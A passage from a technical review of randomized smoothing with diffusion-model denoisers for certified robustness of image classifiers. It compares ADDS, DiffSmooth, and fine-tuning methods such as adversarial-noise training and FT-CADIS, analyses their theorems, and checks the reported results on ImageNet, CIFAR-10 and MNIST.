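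The paper's pseudocode mistakenly sets the starting budget to 1/σ, but the proof needs 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 the printed version would use twice the allowed budget, which corresponds to noise of only 1.41. If the experiments had used it, the radii for σ above 1 would be too large. The results suggest that this is only a misprint. One-shot denoising scores 62.0% at σ = 1.0 and 38.4% at σ = 1.5, so it would get roughly 42% at σ = 1.41, whereas no version of ADDS gets more than 32% at a nominal σ of 2.

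#### What the experiments found

Shpilevskiy and colleagues ran ADDS on the same 250 ImageNet images as their comparison of one-shot and random multi-step denoising, with N = 10,000. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0, in percent:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising (DDS) | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, random finish, 1 vote | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
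| ADDS, random finish, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| ADDS, one-shot finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

At σ = 1.0, ADDS is no better than DDS. At σ = 1.5 and σ = 2.0, ADDS with five votes is 8.4 and 5.2 points ahead of DDS, but only three and two images ahead of DensePure with the same number of votes. Most of this gain over DDS could therefore come from multi-step denoising and voting, and not from looking at the image again.

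The version with a one-shot finish is better evidence that multi-step denoising helps, because it does not vote. It beats DDS by 6.4 points (16 images) at σ = 1.5 and by 4.4 points (11 images) at σ = 2.0, and the authors find that it also stays ahead at larger radii. It nearly matches five-vote DensePure with a single run per certification sample. Its clean accuracy, a more lenient measure, is the highest at all three noise levels, including 60.0% against 55.2% for DDS at σ = 1.5.

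Voting, by contrast, slightly lowered that clean accuracy at the two higher noise levels for both ADDS and DensePure. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that the vote favours the most common label for each noisy copy, which is often wrong on hard images.

They attribute the gain from guidance to a trade-off. When the budget runs out, the current image contains less noise than the noisy copy in DDS, but part of its content comes from the diffusion model instead of the original image. The result is sharper but may show something else, such as a detailed cat where the original was a dog. This fits the lack of improvement at σ = 1.0, where one-shot denoising already gives clear enough images in most cases.

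The comparison omits DensePure with 40 votes, the setting Xiao and colleagues recommend, so it does not show whether ADDS would still be competitive with a full vote.

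## Adding small noise after denoising

Denoising is by far the slowest part of certification, and DensePure denoises each noisy copy up to 40 times. DiffSmooth (Zhang et al., USENIX Security 2023) denoises each copy once, as DDS does, and repeats the classification instead. It adds new noise to several copies of the denoised image and averages a noise-trained classifier's outputs on them, which Zhang et al. call local smoothing.

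### How DiffSmooth labels a noisy copy

1. Add smoothing noise σ to the image, as in DDS.
2. Denoise the noisy copy with one call to the diffusion model, which gives an image x̂.
3. Draw m new noise images with standard deviation σ′, which is at most σ, and add each one to x̂.
4. Run all m images through a classifier trained on noise of level σ′, and average the m sets of class confidences.
5. Return the class with the highest average confidence. This counts as one label.

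The main experiments use m = 21. With N = 10,000 on ImageNet, certifying one image takes 10,000 calls to the diffusion model and 210,000 to the classifier.

The paper sometimes describes the last steps as a majority vote, but its pseudocode averages confidences, which can give a different label. For example, if the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 on three local draws, with the rest on "dog", a vote returns "dog" by two to one, while averaging returns "cat" with confidence 0.6.

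The radius formula is unchanged and contains only σ, because the local noise is part of the base classifier's randomness, which the certificate allows. The pseudocode draws new local noise for every denoised image, but Zhang and colleagues mention "𝑚 fixed sampled" draws in their conference talk slides. If that means all copies share one set of draws, the certificate holds on the same terms as for a shared random seed. In the slides, they also suggest non-Gaussian local noise as future work, which is possible because the proof depends only on the shape of the smoothing noise.

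### Why noise helps after denoising

A noise-trained classifier learns from images with noise of a certain strength, so denoised images, which have almost none, are unfamiliar input. Without added noise after denoising, a BEiT trained on noisy images certifies 76.2% of ImageNet at radius 0, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary BEiT. For ResNet-50, the figures are 48.0% and 67.4%. Adding noise of strength σ′ to the denoised image makes it more like the training data and hides some of the blur and small artefacts left by the denoiser.

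The match is not exact, because the image under the noise is still blurry. Zhang and colleagues could have fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images but thought this would take too much computation on ImageNet. As a compromise, they added slightly more local noise than the classifier was trained on: 0.03 more on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 or 0.02 more on ImageNet. In one ResNet-50 setting, the extra 0.02 raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.6% to 39.6%. In most other settings, the extra noise changed certified accuracy by a percentage point or two.

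Averaging over the local noise also limits how much the classifier's confidence can change when the image changes. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the average confidence over Gaussian noise changes by at most the distance the image moves divided by σ′. With σ′ = 0.5, a class with average confidence 0.9 still has at least 0.61 after a change of length 0.5. Some of the classifiers in the experiments were trained with SmoothAdv (Salman et al., 2019), which uses this average directly. For each training image, it searches for the small perturbation that most reduces the average confidence in the right label over a few noisy copies, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

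Local smoothing can't correct a denoised image that shows the wrong class. If the denoiser turns a cat into a clear picture of a dog, all m noisy versions show the dog. DiffSmooth should therefore help with covariate shift and with a fragile classifier, but not with lost information or hallucinated images. At σ = 1.0, BEiT with DiffSmooth certifies at most 62.2% of images at radius 0, close to the 60.0% that Carlini and colleagues reported for DDS.

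The method is no longer fully off-the-shelf, because it needs a classifier trained on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues reused published ResNets but had to fine-tune BEiT for 30 epochs at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Their results also include BEiT at σ′ = 0.12, which the training details do not mention. Jang and colleagues call the need to train on noisy images a "critical drawback" of randomized smoothing in general, since it makes large classifiers harder to use.

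DiffSmooth relaxes the requirement somewhat, because the classifier's training noise has to match σ′ rather than σ. One BEiT trained at 0.25 can be used at all three smoothing levels, and its certified accuracy is 76.6% at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0, 52.8% at 1.5, 34.0% at 2.0 and 20.0% at 3.0. Choosing the best classifier for each radius improves these figures by at most 0.6 points up to radius 1.5, by 3.6 points at 2.0 and by 4.8 points at 3.0.

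### What Theorem 1 shows

Zhang and colleagues motivate local smoothing with a theorem about where denoised images end up. Let x be the original image, y the noisy input, d the number of pixel values, and x̂ the output of the random multi-step reverse process. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖ + σ · √(d + 2√(d · log(1/η)) + 2 · log(1/η)) + τC.

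The paper writes the factor σ as √(e^{2τ} − 1), which is the same thing, with τ = ½ log(1 + σ²). The constant C comes from an assumed limit on the gradient of the log density of noisy images. (These formulas use the diffusion model's pixel scale. The lengths below are on the usual scale of 0 to 1.)

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so √d is 388. At σ = 0.5, the first term, which is the distance between x and y, is about 194. The square root in the second term is barely larger than √d (390 for η = 0.01), so the second term is about 195. These two terms alone make the bound at least 389. Two images can be at most 388 apart, so every denoised image satisfies the bound.

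The theorem is also uninformative at lower noise. At σ = 0.25, the first two terms add up to about 194. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is typical for ImageNet, two unrelated photographs are only about 125 apart. The bound would therefore hold even if the denoised image were an unrelated photograph.

The remaining term, τC, makes things worse. Strictly, no constant C exists for images with a limited pixel range, because the gradient grows without bound for inputs far outside that range. Counting only typical noisy images at σ = 0.5, this term adds about as much as each of the others, by a rough estimate.

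The bound is this loose because the proof splits the reverse process into a part that adds fresh noise and a part in which the model removes noise, then accounts for the second part only by its largest possible length, as though it could push the image in any direction. Denoising therefore adds to the error in the bound. At σ = 0.5, the noisy image is 194 from the original, which is half the theorem's upper bound for the denoised image.

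Zhang and colleagues comment that if y is close to x and the noise level is moderate, the right-hand side is small and the denoised image will very likely keep its label. In randomized smoothing, however, the smoothing noise always puts y far from x. Even for an attacked image with no smoothing noise, the second term would remain. The theorem shows that very large distances are unlikely and that the limit grows with the noise level and the image size. It does not show that denoising brings the image closer to the original or preserves its class.

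Moreover, the theorem covers the random multi-step process, while DiffSmooth uses one-shot denoising. An ideal one-shot denoiser returns the posterior mean, which has the smallest possible mean squared distance to the original, so it does at least as well as always returning the average ImageNet picture. With the same standard deviation of 0.23, its root-mean-square distance is at most about 89 at any σ. This bound is much better than the theorem's but still too large to guarantee the label.

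Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using the measured average distance between denoised images and their originals. They prove that if this average is T, at most a fraction T/r of the denoised images are further than r from their originals, so at most half are further than 2T. The bound depends on how well the denoiser performs, but closeness in pixels still does not guarantee that an image keeps its class.

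None of these bounds explains why a noise-trained classifier labels denoised images correctly. An error of 0.03 per pixel value, about eight brightness levels out of 255, has an ℓ2 norm of 11.6 on an ImageNet image, while the averaged classifier with σ′ = 0.5 and 99% confidence has a guaranteed radius of about 1.2. Denoising errors are presumably far less harmful than a worst-case perturbation of the same norm, but only experiments can show that. The certificate does not depend on Theorem 1 in any case.

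### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues certified 500 images from each dataset, with the usual N for each. They used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 and the large BEiT transformer on ImageNet. These are the ImageNet results for BEiT, in percent, with the best noise levels for each radius:

| Procedure | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
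| Noise-trained classifier, no denoiser | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| DDS with an ordinary classifier | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS with a noise-trained classifier | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

DiffSmooth leads at every radius, and its lead over the next-best row peaks at 14.6 points at radius 1.5, or about 73 of the 500 images. As with DensePure, accuracy at radius 0 hardly changes, and the gain comes from noisy copies receiving the same label more often. The DDS row uses the figures from Carlini and colleagues, who tested 1,000 images and used a BEiT with a higher input resolution (512 × 512 pixels, against 224 × 224 for DiffSmooth). The higher resolution probably favours DDS.

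The abstract gives a larger improvement at radius 1.5, from 36.0% to 53.0%, but the main table lists 38.4% for the noise-trained BEiT and 38.1% for DDS. The 36.0% appears in the appendix as the result for the noise-trained BEiT at σ = 0.5 only. The 38.4% presumably comes from the same classifier at σ = 1.0, which the appendix leaves out. The improvement over the best baseline is therefore 14.6 points, not 17.

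Two of the paper's other headline comparisons also use a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the reported rise from 42.8% to 59.2% is for a classifier with plain noise training, but the best baseline reaches 63.2%, against 65.6% for the best version of DiffSmooth. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the introduction reports a rise from 42.2% to 48.2% with ResNet-50, but an ensemble in the same table reaches 44.6%.

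The DiffSmooth row also combines different settings. Zhang and colleagues tried nine combinations of σ and σ′ for BEiT and kept the best one at each radius, using the same 500 images for selection and for the reported results. This selection seems to matter little. If σ′ is always about half of σ, the results at the five positive radii in the table are 77.2%, 63.2%, 52.8%, 37.6% and 22.6%, and only the last is more than 0.2 points lower than the result in the table.

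With the ResNets, the benefit depends on how the classifier was trained. Each cell below gives the certified accuracy of the noise-trained classifier alone and then with DiffSmooth:

| Dataset and training | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain noise | 75.0 → 78.2 | 42.8 → 59.2 | 23.0 → 37.4 | 14.0 → 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 73.6 → 82.8 | 57.2 → 62.8 | 37.6 → 41.2 | 28.8 → 32.0 |
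| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv with extra data | 80.8 → 85.4 | 63.2 → 65.6 | 39.4 → 43.6 | 26.2 → 31.4 |
| ImageNet, plain noise | 66.4 → 66.2 | 48.6 → 57.8 | 37.0 → 44.2 | 25.4 → 36.8 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 66.6 → 66.2 | 52.6 → 59.2 | 42.2 → 48.2 | 34.6 → 39.6 |

At positive radii, classifiers trained with plain noise gain the most, 7 to 16 points. SmoothAdv classifiers gain 2 to 7 points, probably because their training has already made them stable. On CIFAR-10, adding DiffSmooth to a plainly trained classifier gives about the same result at radii 0.5 and 1.0 as SmoothAdv training without a denoiser, and on ImageNet it does slightly better.

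### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested local smoothing without a diffusion model by adding the local noise directly to the noisy copies. The smoothing noise was 0.5, the same level the classifiers were trained at. On CIFAR-10, a small amount of local noise made almost no difference. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0 dropped from 56.8% to 32.0% with σ′ = 0.25 and to 2.2% with σ′ = 0.5. A drop was to be expected, because the local noise raises the total noise to 0.56 and 0.71 respectively, more than the classifier had seen in training. The experiment confirms that local smoothing needs a denoised image, but a stricter test would have used classifiers trained for the higher total noise.

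Without local smoothing, the method reduces to DDS with a noise-trained classifier. On ImageNet, this has the lowest certified accuracy in the BEiT table at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, it certifies 37.4%, compared with 25.0% for DDS with an ordinary classifier and 39.4% for the best noise-trained classifier without a denoiser. So putting a denoiser in front of a noise-trained classifier gains little or nothing unless one adds the noise back. These two ablations do not separate the effect of the noise from that of averaging over 21 draws.

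**The size of σ′.** More local noise hides more of the denoiser's errors but also more of the image. For BEiT on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the certified accuracies in percent are:

| Local noise σ′ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 47.8 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 18.6 |
| 0.25 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.50 | 61.4 | 55.8 | 49.2 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 22.6 |
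| 1.00 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 35.4 | 24.8 |

The best σ′ grows with the radius. At σ′ = 1.0, the system loses more than ten points at radius 0 and gains 2.2 at radius 3. For large radii, Zhang and colleagues recommend a σ′ close to σ for classifiers trained with plain noise and about half of σ for SmoothAdv classifiers. BEiT was trained only with plain noise, but its average certified radius is highest when σ′ is half of σ, for both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, so the rule may be specific to ResNets.

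Certified accuracy rose steadily as the number of local draws, m, increased from 1 to 3, 5, 11 and 21. Zhang and colleagues consider five draws enough in practice.

**A fixed number of classifier calls.** DiffSmooth with m = 21 calls the classifier 21 times as often as DDS. To rule out that this explains the gain, Zhang and colleagues held the total number of calls at the DDS level, which means using fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet with BEiT:

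| Radius | DDS, N = 10,000 | DiffSmooth, N = 2,000 and m = 5 | DiffSmooth, N = 1,000 and m = 10 | DiffSmooth, N = 500 and m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| 1.0 | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| 1.5 | 38.1 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| 2.0 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
| 2.5 | not given | 25.7 | – | – |

DiffSmooth is still 4 to 6 points ahead at most positive radii, but at radius 1.5 its lead shrinks from about 15 points to 2, mostly because the number of copies limits the certifiable radius. Even if all 2,000 copies get the same label, the largest certifiable radius is about 2.7σ, or 1.35 at σ = 0.5. The result at radius 1.5 therefore has to come from σ = 1.0, where even the full method reaches only 43.0%. The same limit explains the dashes at radius 2.5, since 1,000 copies allow at most 2.46 at σ = 1.0.

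The 2-point lead at radius 1.5 is within the sampling error of two different test sets. The 4-to-6-point leads elsewhere are about two standard errors, and they are more convincing because they recur at several radii. The comparison also puts DiffSmooth at a disadvantage, because it equalizes the number of classifier calls even though DiffSmooth with m = 5 makes only a fifth as many calls to the much slower diffusion model.

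On CIFAR-10 the budget is 100,000 calls. The best version of DiffSmooth with N = 20,000 and m = 5 certifies 65.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 55.0% and 37.4% for DDS with a noise-trained classifier. Splitting the budget differently between N and m gives similar results up to radius 0.5, which supports the advice to use five draws.

### How later papers treat local smoothing

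Li and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on DiffSmooth, describe local smoothing, like DensePure, as "considerably less efficient" than one-step denoising because it multiplies the computation. Zhang's timings support this for CIFAR-10, where 21 draws take about 2.5 times as long as one, but less so for ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where they take less than 40% longer. Li's experiments do not include DiffSmooth, so they don't show whether its accuracy is worth the extra time.

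Other papers compare their results mainly with DDS, which makes their improvements look larger. Jang and colleagues report 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 on ImageNet and name DDS, with 29.5%, as the best earlier method. DiffSmooth had already reached 37.6%, and compared with that the gain would be 1.8 points instead of 9.9. They may have chosen DDS because they focus on off-the-shelf classifiers, while DiffSmooth needs a noise-trained one.

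Hedayatnia and colleagues likewise leave DiffSmooth out of their CIFAR-10 table, although both use ResNet-110. They claim the best certified accuracy at radii 0.75 (54.6%) and 1.0 (46.6%). DiffSmooth has 51.2% and 41.2% without extra training data, and 57.0% and 43.6% with it. The claim therefore holds at radius 1.0, but at 0.75 it holds only among methods without extra data.

Noise training may become less of a burden. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapts large classifiers to Gaussian noise by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small fraction of the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the adapted classifiers beat denoised smoothing at every noise level without a denoiser. On ImageNet, denoised smoothing with a diffusion model was still ahead by around 10%. DiffSmooth needs this kind of classifier, but the paper does not test its classifiers behind a denoiser with local smoothing.

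## Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images

DiffSmooth adds noise so that denoised images look more like its classifier's training data. One can also leave the images alone and retrain the classifier on them. Carlini and colleagues tried this alongside DDS, and it needs only one more round of ordinary training:

1. Take a training image x with label y and add Gaussian noise at the σ planned for certification.
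2. Denoise it with one call to the diffusion model.
3. Show the result to the classifier with the original label y, and update the classifier's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of its confidence in y.
4. Repeat with fresh noise for several passes over the training set.

For one image and M noisy copies, the loss is

(1/M) · Σᵢ −log f_y(denoise(x + δᵢ)), with each δᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I),

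where f_y is the classifier's confidence in y. The denoiser stays fixed, and certification works as before.

### What retraining can repair

In the earlier example, the clean points are at −1 and +1, σ = 1, and the classifier's boundary is at 0.5. With one-shot denoising, the classifier labels about 81% of noisy copies correctly. Fine-tuning trains it on many denoised values between 0 and 0.5, most of which came from +1, so the boundary moves to 0 and accuracy rises to 84.1%. More training won't raise accuracy further, because in the remaining 15.9% of copies the noise has pushed the point past zero, where the wrong class is more likely.

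Fine-tuning can repair covariate shift, where the denoised image still shows the right class in an unfamiliar style, but it can't bring back a class that the noise has erased. If the denoiser turns a cat into a clear picture of a dog, step 3 trains the classifier on a dog labelled "cat". The classifier should still classify such pictures as dogs, despite the higher training loss, but a large network may memorize their labels instead. Jang and colleagues consider this harmful and leave such images out of training.

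Hedayatnia and colleagues explain why the plain loss helps a smoothed classifier. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log(confidence) over noisy copies is never smaller than −log of the average confidence, so reducing the first also lowers an upper bound on the second. The bound can be loose. If the classifier gives the right label a confidence of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the average loss is 1.20, while the loss at the average confidence of 0.5 is 0.69. Most of the 1.20 comes from the second copy, so denoised images that have lost their class can account for much of the training signal.

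### The CIFAR-10 test

Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned both of their CIFAR-10 classifiers and certified the whole test set. These are the certified accuracies with the best σ at each radius, in percent:

| Classifier | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
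| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

The Wide-ResNet gains 6 to 10 points and the transformer about 3. At σ = 1.0, the Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rises from 13.6% to 29.9%.

This fits the earlier explanation that the Wide-ResNet copes worse with covariate shift and so has more to gain from fine-tuning. Retraining would not have closed the gap between the classifiers if lost information or wrong-class content had caused it. The deterministic sampler, which sharpens the images, also helped the Wide-ResNet far more than the transformer. Like retraining, it reduces the mismatch between the images and the classifier.

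The Wide-ResNet does not catch up everywhere, though. At radius 0, the transformer's lead grows slightly at σ = 0.25, from 4.3 to 5.3 points, and shrinks at σ = 0.5, from 11.2 to 7.0. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet still gets fewer images right, but its predictions agree more often across noisy copies of the images it gets right. At σ = 0.5, it certifies 49% of those images at radius 1.0, while the transformer certifies 44% of the images it gets right.

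Fine-tuning does not recover most of the accuracy lost at high noise. At σ = 1.0, the transformer's accuracy at radius 0 is 48 points below its accuracy on clean images, and plain fine-tuning recovered about 5 of those points in Jang and colleagues' test. At radius 1.0 they got 28.1%, close to Carlini's 29.0%. Much of the remaining loss is probably due to noise destroying information in the images. Khilar's noise-aware classifier learned directly from noisy images, so it had no covariate shift to overcome, but its accuracy still fell to 34.4% at the equivalent of σ = 2.0.

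Carlini and colleagues also say that the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet surpasses earlier randomized smoothing results without external data. Their table supports this only up to radius 0.5. At 0.75 and 1.0, the best earlier methods without extra data reach 52.4% and 39.8%.

### The cost on ImageNet

Carlini's team did not fine-tune on ImageNet. The procedure would be the same as on CIFAR-10, with a new denoiser call for every training image in every pass, but it would take more compute. On CIFAR-10, their pipeline processes 825 images a second, so denoising all 50,000 training images takes about a minute. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and its denoiser has 552 million parameters, eleven times as many as the CIFAR-10 denoiser.

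They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for the ImageNet pipeline at a batch size of 32, at which rate one pass would take 22 GPU-days. The 1.5 seconds is probably the time per batch, because Zhang and colleagues needed only 553 seconds for 10,000 denoisings. In that case, one pass takes 17 to 20 GPU-hours, roughly a thousand times as long as on CIFAR-10.

Jang and colleagues report 11.2 GPU-days to fine-tune a vision transformer on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 with their selective method. Training only 1% of the parameters reduces this to 8.4 GPU-days. The saving may be modest because most of the time goes to denoising, which has to happen either way. They train a separate classifier for each σ, so covering all three levels takes about three times as many GPU-days.

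Fine-tuning on denoised images takes a lot of compute compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but not compared with certification. One pass over the ImageNet training set takes as many denoiser calls as certifying 128 images with N = 10,000.

Much lighter fine-tuning also seems to work. For Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a BEiT classifier with one pass over a random 2% of the ImageNet training set, which took 5.6 GPU-hours. The only change from Carlini's recipe is that σ varies by image. Certified accuracy rose from 54.6% to 60.6% at radius 0.5, from 40.4% to 48.0% at 1.0 and from 28.0% to 33.6% at 1.5. They left the model that predicts σ unchanged, so the gain comes from the classifier. The gain at radius 2.0 was only 1.4 points, perhaps because the certified radius of the predicted σ also limits the final radius in their system.

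### Training on the hardest noise

Plain fine-tuning uses random noise, so the classifier trains mostly on typical denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that it should also train on the ones that are hardest to classify, and they search for noise that produces them.

#### Is the shift a misestimate of the noise?

They attribute covariate shift to the diffusion model's error in estimating the noise, based on the formula x̂ = x + s(ε − ε̂). The formula is correct, but it holds for any denoiser, and its second term is nonzero even for a perfect one.

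In the one-dimensional example, suppose the noisy observation is 0.3. If the original was +1, the noise was −0.7, and if it was −1, the noise was +1.3. An ideal network can't determine which, so it estimates the average noise weighted by probability, about 0.01, and is wrong by 0.71 or 1.29. Most of the "misestimate" comes from the uncertainty that the noise created. Better training of the diffusion model would remove only the part caused by the network's flaws.

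The paper suggests otherwise, saying that training with squared error could bring the one-shot output close to the clean image and turn the diffusion model into a consistency model. But diffusion models are already trained with squared error, and a consistency model's sharp output need not match the original image.

#### The objective

The fine-tuning problem is

min_φ E_(x,y) [ sup_ε −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y ],

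where φ stands for the classifier's weights and x̂(ε) is the denoised image when the added noise is ε. Plain fine-tuning has an average over ε where this has a supremum.

Taken literally, the supremum makes the problem hopeless. For any other image x′, the noise ε = (x′ − x)/s + ε′ produces exactly the noisy copy that x′ would have with noise ε′. The worst noise for a cat therefore paints a dog over it, and no classifier could label that correctly. In practice the method only searches near a random starting point:

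1. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise ε₀, add it to the image, denoise the result and classify it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, back through the classifier and the denoiser.
3. Move every noise value by a step η in whichever direction increases the loss, and keep it within a distance r_adv of where it started.
4. After M such steps, add the final noise to the image, denoise it, and train the classifier on the result with the original label.

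The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments use M = 1, with η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, so each training image requires two denoiser calls and a backward pass through the denoiser, compared with one call in plain fine-tuning.

Changing the noise by Δ is the same as moving the original image by σΔ, since x + σ(ε + Δ) = (x + σΔ) + σε. The method is therefore closely related to SmoothAdv, but it denoises the images before classifying them and uses a separate perturbation for each noise draw. On CIFAR-10, one step of 0.1 moves the image by 5.5σ, well beyond 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. On ImageNet the move is about 20σ. Learning to keep the label under such moves probably explains the gains at large radii better than robustness to misestimated noise does.

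#### Results

For CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a ResNet-110 and 500 test images, with N = 10,000. Certified accuracies are in percent, with the best σ at each radius:

| Classifier behind the denoiser | r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

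At radius 1.0, plain fine-tuning accounts for about 20 of the 24 points gained. The adversarial search adds 4 to 6 points at radii of 0.5 and above. All four figures in the last row come from the classifier for σ = 0.5, so a single deployed system could achieve all of them.

The plain fine-tuning baseline is surprisingly strong. Its ResNet-110 starts 3.1 points behind Carlini's Wide-ResNet and uses the same diffusion model, yet after fine-tuning it is 6.4 points ahead at radius 1.0. The training schedule or the small test sample may explain this, and either would make comparisons within the table more reliable than comparisons with other papers.

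On ImageNet, they used a BEiT-v2 with 87 million parameters, σ of 0.5 and 1.0, and only 100 test images:

| Classifier behind the denoiser | r = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Adversarial noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

Plain fine-tuning gains 5 to 9 points, similar to the gains of Sun and colleagues, which makes the result more believable. The adversarial search adds another 1 to 7 points, but each point here is one image, so a single figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. The claim of state-of-the-art results at every radius holds only against DDS, since DensePure had already reached 77.8% at radius 0.5 and 67.0% at 1.0.

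MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, leaves less room for improvement. DDS with an off-the-shelf LeNet, a small early convolutional network, has a certified accuracy of 89.0% at radius 1.25. Plain fine-tuning raises this to 89.8%, and adversarial fine-tuning with M = 2 raises it to 92.0%. At radius 0.5, the best noise-trained classifier without a denoiser still does better, with 98.2% against 94.6%.

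The paper's average certified radii are too high under its own definition, which counts misclassified images as zero. For the adversarial classifier on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, it reports 1.774, but the certified accuracies in the same table imply an average of at most about 1.17. The reported values match an average over correctly classified images only. Multiplying them by accuracy at radius 0 gives about 0.38 for the off-the-shelf classifier, 0.97 for plain fine-tuning and 1.06 for the adversarial classifier. Their order doesn't change, but the MNIST comparison with noise-trained classifiers mixes two definitions.

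#### What the ablations separate

The comparison between plain and adversarial fine-tuning is the most useful because it keeps the denoiser and the network fixed and changes only how the noise is chosen. The hyperparameter tests are weaker, and the numerical ones use only MNIST.

Hedayatnia and colleagues compare runs with no limit r_adv and with a limit of 0.1, both with M = 1, and conclude that the search works best without a limit. But a single step of η = 0.1 moves each noise value by exactly 0.1, so the limit never takes effect and the two runs follow the same procedure. Their certified accuracies still differ by up to about 2 points, with the unlimited run ahead at σ = 0.5 and behind at σ = 0.25. This difference roughly measures how much results vary between training runs, and it is about as large as the method's 2.2-point advantage on MNIST at radius 1.25.

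They also report that more search steps reduce accuracy at small radii and improve it at large ones. At σ = 1.0, raising M from 1 to 4 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 95.2% to 93.8% and raises it at radius 1.5 from 87.2% to 88.4%. Both changes are within that variation. They chose a step size η that did not visibly change the content of example images.

The paper does not test whether the search has to go through the diffusion model. Perturbing the denoised image directly, as FT-CADIS does in part of its training, would save the second denoiser call and the backward pass.

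## Fine-tuning only on denoised images that keep their class

Hedayatnia and colleagues train their classifier on the denoised images that are hardest for it to classify, and give each one the label of the original photograph. Jang and colleagues take roughly the opposite approach in FT-CADIS (Fine-Tuning with Confidence-Aware Denoised Image Selection), leaving out images that no longer match their original label after denoising. They argue that training on a hallucinated dog labeled "cat" teaches the classifier a wrong association and hurts its accuracy on new images.

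The idea comes from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* by Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), who trained classifiers on Gaussian-noised images without a denoiser. They argued that some noisy copies are better left misclassified, because a classifier could only get them right by memorizing the noise. Their method, CAT-RS, estimates what share of an image's noisy copies the classifier gets right and trains on roughly that share, choosing the copies with the lowest loss. FT-CADIS adapts both CAT-RS loss functions to denoised images.

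### When the old label is false

A picture of a dog labeled "cat" has the wrong label, but a classifier can learn from many such labels how often similar-looking images come from each class. Suppose that 60 of every 100 denoised images with a certain look came from cats and 40 from dogs. If the classifier trains on all of them, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when its confidence in "cat" is 0.6, which is the correct probability and makes "cat" the best guess.

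Filtering removes the images that the classifier gets wrong. If it labels this look "cat", only the 60 cats stay in, so its confidence rises towards 1 and its label doesn't change. If it labels this look "dog", only the 40 dogs stay in, and the training data no longer contain anything that would correct the error.

The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example. Plain fine-tuning moves the classifier's boundary from 0.5 to 0 because most denoised values between 0 and 0.5 came from +1. Selection removes exactly those values because the classifier mislabels them. The remaining values already agree with the boundary at 0.5, so fine-tuning on them should barely move it.

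A neural network is less rigid than this, because what it learns from clear cases also changes how it labels unclear ones. The example is still a reason to doubt that leaving out "false" labels necessarily improves accuracy.

### The training procedure

1. Take a training image x with label y, make M noisy copies, and denoise each with one call to the diffusion model. M is 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
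2. Run the current classifier on the M denoised images and keep those that it labels y.
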